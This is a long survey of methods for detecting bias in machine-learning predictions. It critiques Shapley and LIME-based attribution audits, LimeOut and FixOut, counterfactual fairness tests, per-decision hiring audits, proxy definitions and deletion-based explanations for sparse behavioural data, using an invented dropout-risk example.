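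A developer who confuses the two versions might take the +0.06 to mean that the model uses group, but deleting that column would not change any predictions. The conditional version also gives different explanations for students with the same hours and the same score. A night student from group A gets +0.26 for night study and −0.06 for group. Popoola and Sheppard present only the conditional version in their survey, while LIME's random draws more closely resemble the independent one. An auditor therefore needs to know which version the software uses before interpreting a zero.

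### Where the gap goes

A person's Shapley values always add up to the difference between their prediction and the average prediction, so the attributions must include the 24-point gap between the groups. Averaging the attributions within each group shows which inputs account for it. In the independent version, the attribution to night study averages +0.12 in group B and −0.12 in group A, which accounts for the whole gap. In the conditional version, night study accounts for 12 points and group for the other 12.

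This is probably the best use of attributions for finding bias, because it links a known gap to the features that contribute to it. It requires a record of everyone's group, and it assumes the attributions are equally faithful for both groups, which is not always true. It also doesn't settle whether night study is a legitimate reason to reject someone.

### Dropping the features that look unfair

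Bhargava and colleagues developed LimeOut, a procedure that uses attributions to repair unfair models. The user first lists the sensitive features. LimeOut then explains a varied selection of predictions with LIME, combines the results into a ranking of features, and classifies the model as unfair if sensitive features are among the top ten. For each sensitive feature in the top ten, it trains a new model without that feature. It also trains one model without any of them, and averages the predictions of all the new models.

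The averaging is meant to protect accuracy. One test used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The original logistic regression was right 82.65% of the time, and its top ten features included race, sex and marital status. Removing all three lowered accuracy to 81.97%, but averaging the four new models raised it to 84.18%. Race and marital status left the top ten, and the contribution of sex fell from 1.80 to 0.48. On a set of German credit records, dropping every flagged feature cut accuracy from 74.67% to 69%, and averaging restored it to 74.67%.

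Alves, Bhargava and colleagues (2020), in *Making ML models fairer through explanations*, tried LimeOut on five datasets with four kinds of model. Accuracy barely changed, and all the LIME rankings they printed showed less reliance on sensitive features. They also compared outcomes by group, a tougher test. Most of these measures improved on the German credit data, though not for foreign workers. They mostly stayed the same on the income data and on records of law students taking the bar exam. Equal opportunity across marital status got worse for one income model. The paper's claim of "consistent improvements in most metrics" overstates these results.

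The results for mortgages and credit card defaults are less favourable to the method. The models that LimeOut flagged already looked fairly good on most of the group measures, so developers who followed the attribution test would be repairing models whose outcomes gave little cause for concern. The mortgage results also depended on how many features the test covered. All four models passed when it covered the ten most important features, but three failed when it covered fifteen.

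*Reducing Unintended Bias of ML Models on Tabular and Textual Data* (Alves, Amblard and colleagues, 2021) describes a successor called FixOut, which works with any attribution method. A single sensitive feature near the top of the ranking is enough to trigger a repair, so the test is very easy to fail. The German credit data have 20 features, three of them sensitive. If FixOut ranked the features at random, at least one of the three would land in the top ten 89% of the time. For the income data, with 14 features, the figure is 99%. The law school data have only 11 features, so a list of ten must include a sensitive one.

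The researchers ran each test 50 times. The law school models failed every time in every setting, the income models failed 45 to 50 times, and the credit models failed 38 to 50 times. Random lists would have produced much the same results.

FixOut can also choose the length of the list automatically, but then the result depends on another setting. A logistic regression model of the law school data, explained with LIME, failed 47 times out of 50 at one end of that setting's tested range, where the list averaged 8.6 features, and never at the other, where it averaged 1.3. The size of a feature's contribution is more informative than whether the model passes or fails.

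The repair also does not fully remove a feature. If FixOut drops three features, it averages four models, and each dropped feature remains in two of them. With seven dropped features, each remains in six of the eight models. Alves and colleagues encountered this problem in a detector of offensive tweets, where the features are words, and addressed it by dropping words in groups. The influence of the chosen words, as measured by LIME, then fell consistently, often by nearly half. When measured by SHAP, one slur rose in the ranking even though its contribution had shrunk.

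*Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms in Demography* (2022), by other researchers, applied LimeOut to predictions about people's first job, education and religiosity, and again reported less reliance on sensitive features at the same accuracy. In September 2023, the FixOut team announced that the tool had become part of a startup project.

### A model that is merely blind

Deck and colleagues contrast LimeOut with an objection from Balkir and colleagues (2022), who suspect that such techniques can at best produce a "colourblind" model, one that ignores a protected attribute even when it receives it. Researchers call this *fairness through unawareness* and have long criticised it because other inputs can act as proxies for the attribute. The school's model already makes no use of group membership, so this repair would not help group B.

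Removing group from a model's inputs can still reduce a gap. Suppose another school's model predicted applicants' dropout risk from group alone, giving 0.52 to everyone in B and 0.28 to everyone in A, and study hours made no difference to dropout within either group. If the developer replaces group with study hours and retrains the model, night students get about 0.47 and day students about 0.33, because most night students come from B. The gap in mean risk between the groups falls from 24 points to about 9. However, studying at night now raises a student's predicted risk only because it is correlated with group membership, and a night student from A goes from 0.28 to about 0.47. Adding more proxies for group would bring back more of the original gap.

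The income data show signs of the same effect. LimeOut left in the feature "relationship", which has values such as "husband" that reveal both sex and marital status. In a random forest, this feature's contribution rose from 0.22 to 0.41 after the repair, more than that of sex. In the repaired logistic regression it fell from 0.24 to 0.07, so the substitution does not always happen. Bhargava and colleagues recognized the danger and wrote that LimeOut also removes features correlated with the sensitive ones. But the procedure they describe drops only the features that the user listed, and "relationship" is still among the top ten features in both repaired models.

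FixOut's designers acknowledge that it aims to make models blind to sensitive features. Alves and colleagues say that fairness through unawareness inspired the method, and in Alves's doctoral thesis, *Hybrid processing for algorithmic fairness* (2022), the chapter on FixOut is titled "Mitigating unfairness through unawareness". Their stated goal is *process fairness*, meaning that a model should not use sensitive features to reach its decisions, whatever the outcomes, so a blind model meets it. In legal terms, this goal addresses disparate treatment but largely leaves out disparate impact.

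*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* offers a more substantial answer, because it also measures outcomes. Instead of dropping words that refer to race, gender or religion, the researchers penalised hate speech detectors during training for relying on them:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ measures the model's mistakes, $L_{\text{debias}}$ is the average attribution to the group words, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty consistently reduced the differences between groups in how much hate speech the detectors missed, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. Gains on other measures depended on the kind of bias. Earlier work had found that suppressing attributions could make a model less fair. The researchers think they did better because they chose $\alpha$ with fairness in mind, whereas the earlier researchers considered only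 accuracy.

Training a model with a penalty for high attributions might only hide its bias from anyone who later inspects them. The researchers therefore tested whether attributions could still identify unfair predictions after this training. Methods that delete a word and record how the output changes worked about as well as before. Methods that read the model's attention weights did much worse, especially when the penalty was also based on attention.

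Attributions were also a poor guide to which of several models was the fairest. No attribution method consistently matched measuring unfairness directly on a separate set of comments, which often took less computation. Measuring it directly meant replacing the group words in a comment with those of another group and recording how much the prediction changed. Because this changes only the group words, the study provides no evidence that attributions can detect predictions that are unfair because of a proxy, such as dialect.

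### What the theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. The result covers methods that are *complete*, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and *linear*, meaning that the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of the attributions for each model. Examples include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from the baseline to the case being explained.

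Even in a model with a single input, an attribution does not show how changing that input would change the prediction. Suppose the school predicts dropout from weekly hours of night study, and a student with ten hours gets 0.60 against an average of 0.40. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference, so hours gets +0.20. But the predicted risk could be rising, falling or flat around ten hours, as long as the average over all students stays at 0.40, so the student cannot tell from the +0.20 whether one hour less would lower the predicted risk.

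This requires a model flexible enough to behave one way near the student and another way elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues say that neural networks easily meet their flexibility condition. The school's original formula doesn't, because it can produce only two scores. LIME isn't one of their examples and need not be complete. Its coefficients for the night student add up to 0.40, but the prediction is only 0.20 above average.

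The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but they may still often be useful. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. Answering the student's question takes one extra run, changing ten hours to nine.

Popoola and Sheppard address fairness more directly. They call explanations fair if people who are alike in every relevant respect get the same distribution of explanations, whichever group they belong to:

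$$P(E(X)\in\cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,\,A=a)=P(E(X)\in\cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}}=x,\,A=b)$$

$E(X)$ is the explanation, $A$ is the protected attribute (with values $a$ and $b$), and $X_{\text{rel}}$ contains all features except the protected attribute and its proxies.

A dishonest developer can design an unfair model so that after-the-fact explanations make it look fair. Building on demonstrations of this, Popoola and Sheppard state that any method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs will give identical explanations for some fair model and some unfair one. Their proof sketch relies on a model designed to deceive, so it shows that such methods can't guarantee detecting unfairness that a developer is hiding. It doesn't show how often explanations mislead people about models built in good faith. Popoola and Sheppard also describe after-the-fact methods in general as "structurally incapable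 of certifying procedural fairness", but the proof doesn't support that claim for methods that use information from inside the model, such as Integrated Gradients.

They also argue that nobody can use observational data to establish whether explanations are fair without making causal assumptions. The school example shows where this is right. If night study is a relevant feature, the definition compares night students in A with night students in B. They get the same explanations under the independent version of the Shapley value, which makes the explanations fair, but different ones under the conditional version, which makes them unfair. If night study is a proxy, there is no relevant feature left to match on, so the definition compares everyone in A with everyone in B. The explanations are then unfair under both versions, because four times as many people in B have night study counted against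 them. Admissions records show that night study is more common in B but not why, so we can't tell from them whether to treat it as a proxy.

Popoola and Sheppard's own reasoning is different, and they argue for it without proving it. They say the definition compares the same person as a member of each group, whereas data show each person in only one. But the formula above compares different people. An auditor who has decided which features are relevant, and has enough matching people from both groups, can estimate both sides of the formula from ordinary records. The auditor needs causal assumptions to decide which features are relevant, and to work out what would have happened to the same student as a member of the other group.

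## Would the prediction change for a member of another group?

The most direct way to test whether group membership affects a prediction is to change the group in the person's record and run the model again. American courts have asked a similar question about employers. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) quotes a ruling that the central question in any employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way towards an employee of a different race if "everything else had been the same".

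The school passes this simple test, since changing a night student's group from B to A leaves the risk at 0.60.

### Changing what the group causes

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose a more demanding test. A person's group can affect other facts about them, such as where they live or when they can study, and this test changes those facts too. It has three steps:

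1. Use the person's record to infer background factors that nobody recorded, such as how motivated they are.
2. Change their group.
3. Keep the background factors fixed, work out everything else that the new group would have changed, and run the model on the result.

If being in group B leads people to study at night, the two tests give different answers for the night student:

| Change to the record | Predicted risk | Decision |
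|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | Refuse |
| Group only | 0.60 | Refuse |
| Group and night study | 0.20 | Admit |

A model is *counterfactually fair* if, for every person and every possible prediction $y$,

$$P(\hat Y_{G\leftarrow B}(U)=y \mid x,\,G=B)=P(\hat Y_{G\leftarrow A}(U)=y \mid x,\,G=B)$$

and likewise for members of A. Here $x$ is the rest of the person's record, $U$ stands for the background factors, and $\hat Y_{G\leftarrow A}$ is the prediction the person would have received as a member of A. The formula contains probabilities because the record doesn't fully determine the background factors.

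The last row of the table assumes that this student would have studied by day as a member of A, which is likely but not certain. Suppose the two groups have the same mix of background factors. Of 100 students in B, 80 study at night, but only 20 of the 100 would do so as members of A. At least 60 of the 80 night students would therefore have studied by day, and possibly all of them. The school's rule fails the test either way, but its records can't show whether the probability that a night student would have studied by day is 75%, 100% or something in between.

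The verdict also depends on whether night study is a legitimate reason to refuse someone. If it is, the school can leave it unchanged in the test, and the refusal stands. Another essay in Phenomenal World (2019) describes *path-specific* versions of the test, which allow this by permitting effects of race along routes "deemed 'fair'", though someone still has to decide which routes are fair.

### Two tests, opposite verdicts

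The two tests are easy to confuse. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), for example, explains counterfactual fairness with a loan applicant whose race changes while "all other attributes remain constant". That example describes the simple test, whereas Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what the protected attribute does not cause.

Their car insurance example shows why the difference matters. An insurer can't observe aggressive driving, but aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, although they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driver's preference for red equals their aggression, plus 2 points if they belong to that group.

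An insurer that charges by fondness for red alone will overcharge the group. One that also records race can subtract the 2 points that group membership adds to fondness. A member with an aggression of 3 has a fondness of 5, and the formula correctly returns 3. If we change only this driver's race, the formula no longer subtracts anything and returns 5, so it fails the simple test. If we also lower fondness to 3, as it would be for the same driver outside the group, the formula still returns 3, so it is counterfactually fair. The formula that ignores race passes the simple test but is not counterfactually fair.

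### What the causal model has to supply

The second test requires a causal model. Kusner and colleagues admit that parts of such a model are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, and recommend treating these parts as provisional conjectures. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), which examines credit decisions, avoids causal models because accurate ones are hard to build. It instead compares the explanations given to applicants who have similar merit but belong to different groups, so someone has to define merit.

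The safest way to build a counterfactually fair model is to use only features that the protected attribute does not affect. The school has no such features, so it would have to predict 0.40 for every applicant. Kusner and colleagues faced the same problem with records of 21,790 American law students. They wanted to predict first-year grades but believed that race and sex affected both entrance scores and earlier grades.

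The researchers tried two solutions. The first predicted first-year grades from an estimate of each student's underlying "knowledge", which they assumed to be independent of race and sex. The second used how far a student's scores were above or below those predicted from their race and sex. The typical error was 0.873 for a model with every feature and 0.894 for one without race and sex. It rose to 0.929 for the first solution and 0.918 for the second. Part of that increase may not be a real loss, because the researchers thought the first-year grades were biased too. When they checked whether the ordinary models were counterfactually fair, they assumed their own causal model was true.

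All this work may achieve no more than demographic parity. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies parity. Counterfactual fairness requires that members of B get the scores they would have got as members of A. If both groups have the same mix of background factors, those scores have the same distribution as the scores A actually gets.

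It is less clear whether demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues point out that averages can look equal even when half the people would do much better in the other group and half much worse. Rosenblatt replies that any algorithm with demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial modification. In Rosenblatt's tests, two simple methods beat three purpose-built ones on fairness, accuracy and efficiency.

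*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes that the two are equivalent. It defends scoring applicants on all the circumstances they might have faced, not just the ones they did. It also acknowledges that a disadvantaged applicant admitted this way may still be less likely to graduate. At the school, 60% of the night students would still drop out unless something else changed.

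### Auditing one hiring decision at a time

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, does without a causal model. The audit requires only the ability to run a hiring system twice for each candidate. The auditor first divides the features into *merit* features, which a fair system may use, and protected attributes and their proxies, which it may not. The auditor then resets everything in the second set to a *privileged baseline*, meaning the values of whichever group does better on each attribute, and scores the candidate again. The difference is the *shift*:

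$$\Delta(x)=s(x)-s(x_{P\to 0})$$

The original score is $s(x)$, and $x_{P\to 0}$ is the candidate's record after the reset. If $s(x)$ and $s(x_{P\to 0})$ are on opposite sides of the threshold, the decision is a *flip*. If the candidate was rejected but would have advanced with the reset record, Barach calls the decision *harmed*.

Barach chose this baseline over the average candidate, arguing that an average could produce a shift even when a decision used no protected information. This is wrong because a system that ignores a feature gives the same score whatever its value. The privileged baseline still has the advantage of addressing what a rejected candidate probably wants to know.

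At the school, the shift is zero if the auditor classifies night study as merit, but 0.40 if the auditor classifies it as a proxy, which makes the refusal a harmed decision. The audit can't determine which classification is right. Barach treats age as protected in one dataset and as merit in the other.

Those datasets are the COMPAS records and Adult, the census income data from the LimeOut tests. Barach trained a logistic regression on each, with protected attributes among the inputs, and treated a high predicted income in Adult as advancing to the next stage of hiring. Barach reset sex, race and being 40 or over in Adult, and only race in COMPAS. The experiments therefore used the simple test and did not reset less obvious proxies.

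On Adult, the size of the shift identified flips with an AUC of 0.963. Flagging people by group membership scored 0.672, and flagging those closest to the threshold scored 0.883. Protected features' share of a decision's total attribution scored 0.265, worse than chance. The last result shows that a large influence need not change a decision. With a threshold of 0.50, removing 0.10 from a risk of 0.55 reverses a refusal, while removing 0.30 from a risk of 0.95 does not.

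The score of 0.963 is much less informative. Barach defines a truly biased decision as one that flips, meaning that the shift crosses the threshold. The detector therefore measures the same quantity that defines the right answer, which partly guarantees a high score. On COMPAS, where there was only one attribute to reset, the AUC was 1.000. Neither result shows whether the audit finds decisions that a court or an experienced recruiter would independently consider discriminatory.

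Barach also reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts finds 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% when reviewers go by group. Finding 80% of them requires reviewing 34% of decisions. But an auditor doesn't need to search this way, because the two model runs that produce the shift also show which decisions harmed a candidate. Reviewing only those decisions, which make up 0.90% of the total, or about 130 of the 14,653 in the test, would find all the harmed candidates.

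In the other flips, about 7.1% of all decisions, candidates advanced but would have been rejected at the baseline. They make up more than half of the 12.8% who advanced. The most likely cause is age, because Barach lists people aged 40 or over as disadvantaged even though they tend to earn more than younger people.

When Barach reversed every flip, the ratio of women's rate of advancing to men's rose from 0.078 to 0.449, still well short of the 0.80 that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. Barach attributes the shortfall to merit features, such as education and working hours, that correlate with protected attributes. The improvement came largely from rejecting more men. The reported figures imply that men's rate fell from about 18% to 8%, while women's rose from about 1.4% to 3.6%. On COMPAS, the ratio for race rose from 0.645 to 0.703.

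The explanations candidates would receive are also incomplete. One rejected candidate scored 28.1 but would have scored 66.3 at the baseline, a shift of −38.1 points. The itemised reasons were −9.83 for being female, −7.16 for age and −4.52 for race, which add up to only −21.5 and leave more than 40% of the shift unexplained. These figures come from a linear approximation of the hiring model, and Barach warns that such an approximation describes strongly non-linear systems less well.

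### Patterns that no single case shows

The explanation "You would have passed if you had gone to the other school" may suggest sex discrimination if girls receive it far more often than boys, even though it doesn't mention sex. Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) look for such patterns in *PreCoF* by collecting counterfactual explanations for many people.

One way to measure direct bias is to count the people for whom changing only the protected attribute would reverse a bad result. In a model of who passes the bar exam, 45 people predicted to fail would have been predicted to pass if they were white, and only 3 if they were non-white.

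To look for proxies for the protected attribute, PreCoF retrains the model without it. For each person with a bad result, it then changes one feature at a time to a range of common values and tests which changes reverse the decision. A feature's PreCoF score is the percentage of rejected people in the protected group for whom changing it reverses the decision, minus the same percentage in the other group. If being taller would get every rejected woman hired but only 10% of rejected men, height scores 90 percentage points.

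The table gives the highest-scoring feature in four of the five datasets, and the gap in percentage points between the groups' rates of favourable predictions for three versions of the model.

| Prediction and protected group | Top feature | All features | Without protected attribute | Without top feature either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | Marital status | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| No reoffending, foreigners | National group | 17.5 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
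| Above-average grades, girls | School attended | 4.3 | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| Passing the bar, non-white | Entrance test score | 15.9 | 14.3 | 7.5 |

In the grades data, girls did better than boys at both schools, but more of them attended the school with lower grades. The full model was directly biased against boys, three of whom would have received a better prediction as girls. When the researchers removed sex from the model, it could no longer account for girls' better performance, and the gap against girls more than doubled. An auditor who checked only whether changing a student's sex changed the prediction would have concluded that boys were the disadvantaged group.

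PreCoF would find nothing at the school that refuses night students, because switching to daytime study would reverse every refusal in both groups. Night study therefore scores 100% minus 100%, or zero. The method compares people who were refused, so it can miss a proxy that causes more refusals in one group if that proxy is the usual reason for refusal in both. It also misses people who would need to change two features at once. Goethals and colleagues found that in one dataset every feature appeared more often in the explanations for the unprotected group, because its refused members were closer to the threshold.

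### When is a feature a proxy?

Goethals and colleagues leave it to policymakers to decide whether a feature is justified. In an example they borrow from Wachter and colleagues, height may be a valid requirement for a firefighter but would probably only be a proxy for sex when choosing a chief executive. The correlation between height and sex is the same in both cases, so no measure of correlation could show which use is justified.

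*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) uses logic to define proxies. It defines an explanation as a set of facts about a person that guarantees the model's decision whatever their other features are, where every fact in the set is needed. It also adds *background knowledge*, the constraints that all real people satisfy. Under its definition, a feature is a proxy if, in some context, it reveals the protected attribute with certainty when the context alone would not.

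Sonna and Grastien give the example of Yahya, a man whom a model rates as a good credit risk. The explanation combines his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, his single status and his wish to buy a car. It doesn't mention gender, but the German credit data contain no single women borrowing for a car, so the explanation can apply only to men. Sonna and Grastien therefore count the decision as biased.

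The example also shows a weakness in the simple test. Changing Yahya's gender creates a single woman who wants a car loan, and the data include no one like her. Sonna and Grastien prove that whenever a proxy exists, two models can make the same prediction for every real person even though one passes the simple test and the other fails, because their predictions differ only for people who don't exist.

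However, a constraint learned from one dataset can be false in general. For example, single women do borrow money for cars. Requiring certainty is also very strict. Night study leaves a 20% chance that a student belongs to A, so by this definition it isn't a proxy for B, even though it produces a 60-point gap in refusals.

Sonna and Grastien argue that Yahya's decision is fair even though it is biased. They match his explanation to one for a woman who isn't single and has the same age, savings and loan length, and the model rates her as a good risk too. They conclude that bias may sometimes be necessary for fairness, because the same aptitude can appear differently in different groups. This is plausible, and it fits the car insurance example. But their method requires a rule for deciding which men and women have equal aptitude, which they assume rather than derive from the data. Dwork and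 colleagues had the same difficulty justifying a measure of how similar two people are.

### Can anyone change only a person's race?

All these tests imagine a person whose race or sex is different, and some philosophers and legal scholars think this makes no sense. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), a blog post, sets out the objection that changing a person's race and nothing else treats race as mere skin colour. Race also shapes where people live, how others treat them and what opportunities they have. Someone born another race would have led a different life, and it is unclear which parts of the real person's record should stay the same.

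*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) goes further and says that the whole counterfactual model of discrimination "is wrong". In this view, calling an action discrimination both describes and condemns it, so a causal effect can't establish discrimination. We first need an account of what makes race the social category it is, and a moral theory of how people should be treated given that account.

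Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race would allow a programmer to change it like any other variable. If races don't exist, there is nothing to change. If history and power created them, nobody can separate a person's race from those circumstances. The remaining option is that race is a set of biological traits, a view they reject as scientifically outdated.

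*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* lists three common responses among researchers: giving up on causal methods, as Kohler-Hausmann recommends; treating race as a bundle of components and changing those; and changing only what the decision-maker perceives. Kusner and colleagues use elements of the last two. They regard a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all together. For example, experimenters can change the race an employer perceives by randomising the names on job applications.

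Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that there is no agreed perception of race. This makes such experiments harder to interpret, but an employer who calls back fewer applicants with one kind of name has still treated those applicants differently. Some researchers go further and equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question. They warn that courts could use such studies to establish or discredit claims of discrimination.

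*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) is more optimistic and finds no objection in principle to causal models of discrimination. It represents race as a high-level variable and requires researchers to specify which lower-level facts make it up, but it leaves open how to define social categories and their effects. Hu writes in a draft book chapter, *Discrimination, Causation, and Detecting Normative Phenomena*, that the disputed approach remains "very popular".

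The objection is less damaging to the simple test when a computer model makes the decision. Group membership is then a column in a table, and anyone can change it and see whether the output changes. If it does, the model uses the column, regardless of what race or sex really is. The objection is more serious for counterfactual fairness, which depends on what the rest of the record would have contained if the person had belonged to another group.

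Goethals and colleagues note that discrimination law in several countries doesn't require proof that the protected attribute caused the outcome, so a causal test may miss discrimination that a court would recognise.

Kasirzadeh and Smart list ten questions for developers to answer before using counterfactuals, rather than calling for a ban. The questions include what the developers take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and what justifies keeping almost everything else about a person fixed. A developer at the school would have to explain why a student's hours should stay the same when the student's group changes.

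## What can be explained from few records of each person?

The invented school's scores matched the true dropout rates exactly, but real institutions have to estimate such rates from past cases and often have too few. Some have only a handful of observations of each person, as Duolingo did for most of its learners. Others record thousands of possible actions, such as page likes, visits and purchases, but each person has taken only a few of them. Others have plenty of records but hardly any cases of the outcome, as on Twitter.

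### What a small count can support

Suppose a student reads that 20% of past students with the same record dropped out. If the figure comes from 6 dropouts among 30 students, its 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the count) runs from about 9.5% to 37%. With 600 dropouts among 3,000 students, the interval narrows to about 19% to 21%, but the explanation reads the same. If the school rejected anyone with a risk above 25%, the smaller sample would not be enough to tell whether the student was above or below that cutoff.

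Counts for a single person are usually even smaller. A language learner who has failed one of seven lessons has a failure rate of 14%, with an interval of about 3% to 51%.

When outcomes are rare, even a large dataset can contain too few events. Suppose people in one group pass on links at Twitter's base rate of 0.0007, and people in another at twice that rate. The number of cases an auditor needs from each group is roughly

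$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The constants give the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the 5% level. The answer is about 34,000 cases per group, which would contain only about 24 events in one group and 48 in the other. In a sample of 1,000 cases from the group with the doubled rate, there would be no events at all about a quarter of the time. An audit of that size that finds no difference is therefore hardly any evidence that there is none.

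### Borrowing from other people

The usual remedy is to use information about other people, which in a sense every prediction does. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, show that predicting one person's outcome means estimating the average outcome among everyone with an identical record. Their dataset had 12,942 features, so even if each were a yes-or-no answer, there would be $2^{12{,}942}$ possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Almost nobody has an exact match, so a model has to learn from similar people. S3D does this by grouping similar people into the same block.

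A gentler method, *partial pooling*, moves each group's own rate towards the overall rate:

$$\text{estimate}=\frac{n\,\bar y+k\,m}{n+k}$$

The group has $n$ people and a rate of $\bar y$, the overall rate is $m$, and $k$ sets how strongly the method pulls the group's rate toward the overall rate. Analysts usually choose $k$ from the data, making it larger when groups seem to differ little. Suppose the overall dropout rate is 20% and $k$ is 70. A group of 30 students with 12 dropouts has a rate of 40%, but its pooled estimate is 26%. A group of 3,000 students with the same 40% rate has a pooled estimate of 39.5%.

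Pooling usually improves predictions, because extreme rates in small groups are often due to chance. But some small groups really are different, and pooling hides the difference. If the true rate in a group of 30 were 5%, and its records showed exactly that, the estimate would be 15.5%, about three times the true rate. The overall rate makes up 70% of the weight in that estimate, so an explanation of a member's score would mostly describe people outside the group.

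A model that ignores group membership pools the records of all groups. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) assembled records of 17,542 releases from prisons in Catalonia, only 655 of which were of women. Within five years, 47% of the women and 38% of the men had gone back to prison for a new offence. The overall rate of 39% is close to the men's rate but 8 points below the women's.

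The error rates for women are harder to estimate precisely. The researchers tested their models on 1,881 releases from 2019. If the share of women was the same as in the full data, about 70 of those releases were of women, and perhaps 20 to 30 of the women reoffended. Correcting the prediction for one of them would change the share of female reoffenders that a model missed by 3 to 5 percentage points. With the researchers' preferred method, the largest gap between any two groups in the share of reoffenders missed was 5.9 points.

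### When almost every feature is empty

Predicting from films watched or pages liked creates a different difficulty because there are so many features. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of guessing people's gender from the films they have watched. Each film is a feature, with a 1 for people who have seen it and a 0 for everyone else. A linear model gives each film one weight, so it would be readable with ten films. With thousands, nobody can take in all the weights, and for any one person nearly all of them are multiplied by zero.

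Reading only the largest weights doesn't solve this, because a page can have a huge weight and almost no visitors. In *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data*, Moeyersoms, d'Alessandro and colleagues (2016) examined a model that used several million web addresses to predict interest in a luxury retailer. They kept the highest-ranked sites, set the others to zero, and counted how many interested customers the model still identified. Ranking sites by weight identified only about half as many customers as ranking them by their total contribution to individual explanations. Ebay.com came 17th by weight but first in one of the rankings by total contribution, because so many customers had visited it.

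One way to explain a single prediction from such data is to delete recorded actions until the prediction changes. The explanation is a set of actions whose joint removal changes the prediction, while removing only some of them does not. Suppose an online course flags students as likely to drop out if they score 5 points or more, and one student has this record:

| Recorded action | Points |
|---|---|
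| Logged in after midnight | +7 |
| Opened the refunds page | +5 |
| Watched a lecture at double speed | +4 |
| Opened the syllabus | +1 |
| Posted in the forum | −3 |

The total is 14. A search method called SEDC, which Martens and Provost devised to explain how software classifies documents, would proceed as follows:

1. Delete each action on its own and run the model again. Removing the midnight login lowers the score most, to 7, but the student still gets a flag.
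2. Keep that deletion and try adding each of the others. Removing the refunds page as well brings the score down to 2, which removes the flag.
3. If nothing had worked, continue from whichever set had lowered the score most.

The explanation is that the model would not have flagged the student without the midnight login and the visit to the refunds page. There are other valid explanations, because deleting the midnight login and the double-speed lecture would also have prevented the flag, as would deleting the refunds page visit, the lecture and the syllabus.

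For linear models, SEDC always finds a smallest possible explanation. Checking every combination would guarantee this for any model, but it takes too long. Ramon and colleagues needed almost two hours to do it for one user with 34 films, whose smallest explanation contained six. There are more than 1.3 million ways to choose six films from 34.

A comparison of SEDC with two hybrids, LIME-C and SHAP-C, covered ten behavioural datasets and three text datasets. The hybrids calculate attributions once and then delete actions in order, starting with the highest ranked. An explanation counted as a success if it had no more than 30 features. With linear models, all three methods explained at least 97% of positive predictions on average. On a dataset about dropout, where people had nearly 50 recorded actions each, the median explanation contained three actions, compared with 8.5 when actions were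 deleted largely at random.

Non-linear models were harder to explain. LIME-C succeeded in 92% of cases on average, SHAP-C in 89% and SEDC in 88%. SEDC was usually the fastest. But in some models no single deletion changed the score, so SEDC had to choose one arbitrarily and continue, and it could reach its limit of 50 steps. On Facebook data, SEDC explained 70% of a neural network's predictions, compared with 93% for LIME-C. Ramon and colleagues therefore favour LIME-C overall.

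SHAP-C failed in a more worrying way on records of fraud, where positive cases were extremely rare. For people with more than 12 recorded actions, it gave every action an attribution of zero, which an auditor could have wrongly taken to mean that the actions were irrelevant. Sampling 7,000 altered records instead of 5,000 fixed the problem.

Deletion also can't explain some predictions, however much computing is used. On data from the photo site Flickr, people had only about three recorded actions on average, yet none of the methods explained more than 29% of the neural network's positive predictions. With so few actions to delete, the step limit is unlikely to be the cause. The network probably still gave many of these people a positive prediction when all their actions were deleted. Deleting actions can't explain a prediction that depends on what someone has *not* done, such as never having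 taken out a loan.

### Many explanations, one bias

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) applies deletion to a simulated advertising campaign for people over 50. A model used 10,822 Facebook pages to estimate the chance that each user was over 50, and the campaign targeted anyone above 41.1%. One target was a 34-year-old with a score of 42%. Removing any one of the user's Likes for Paul McCartney, Elvis Presley or Neil Young would have cancelled the advert. So many single deletions worked partly because the score was less than one percentage point above the threshold.

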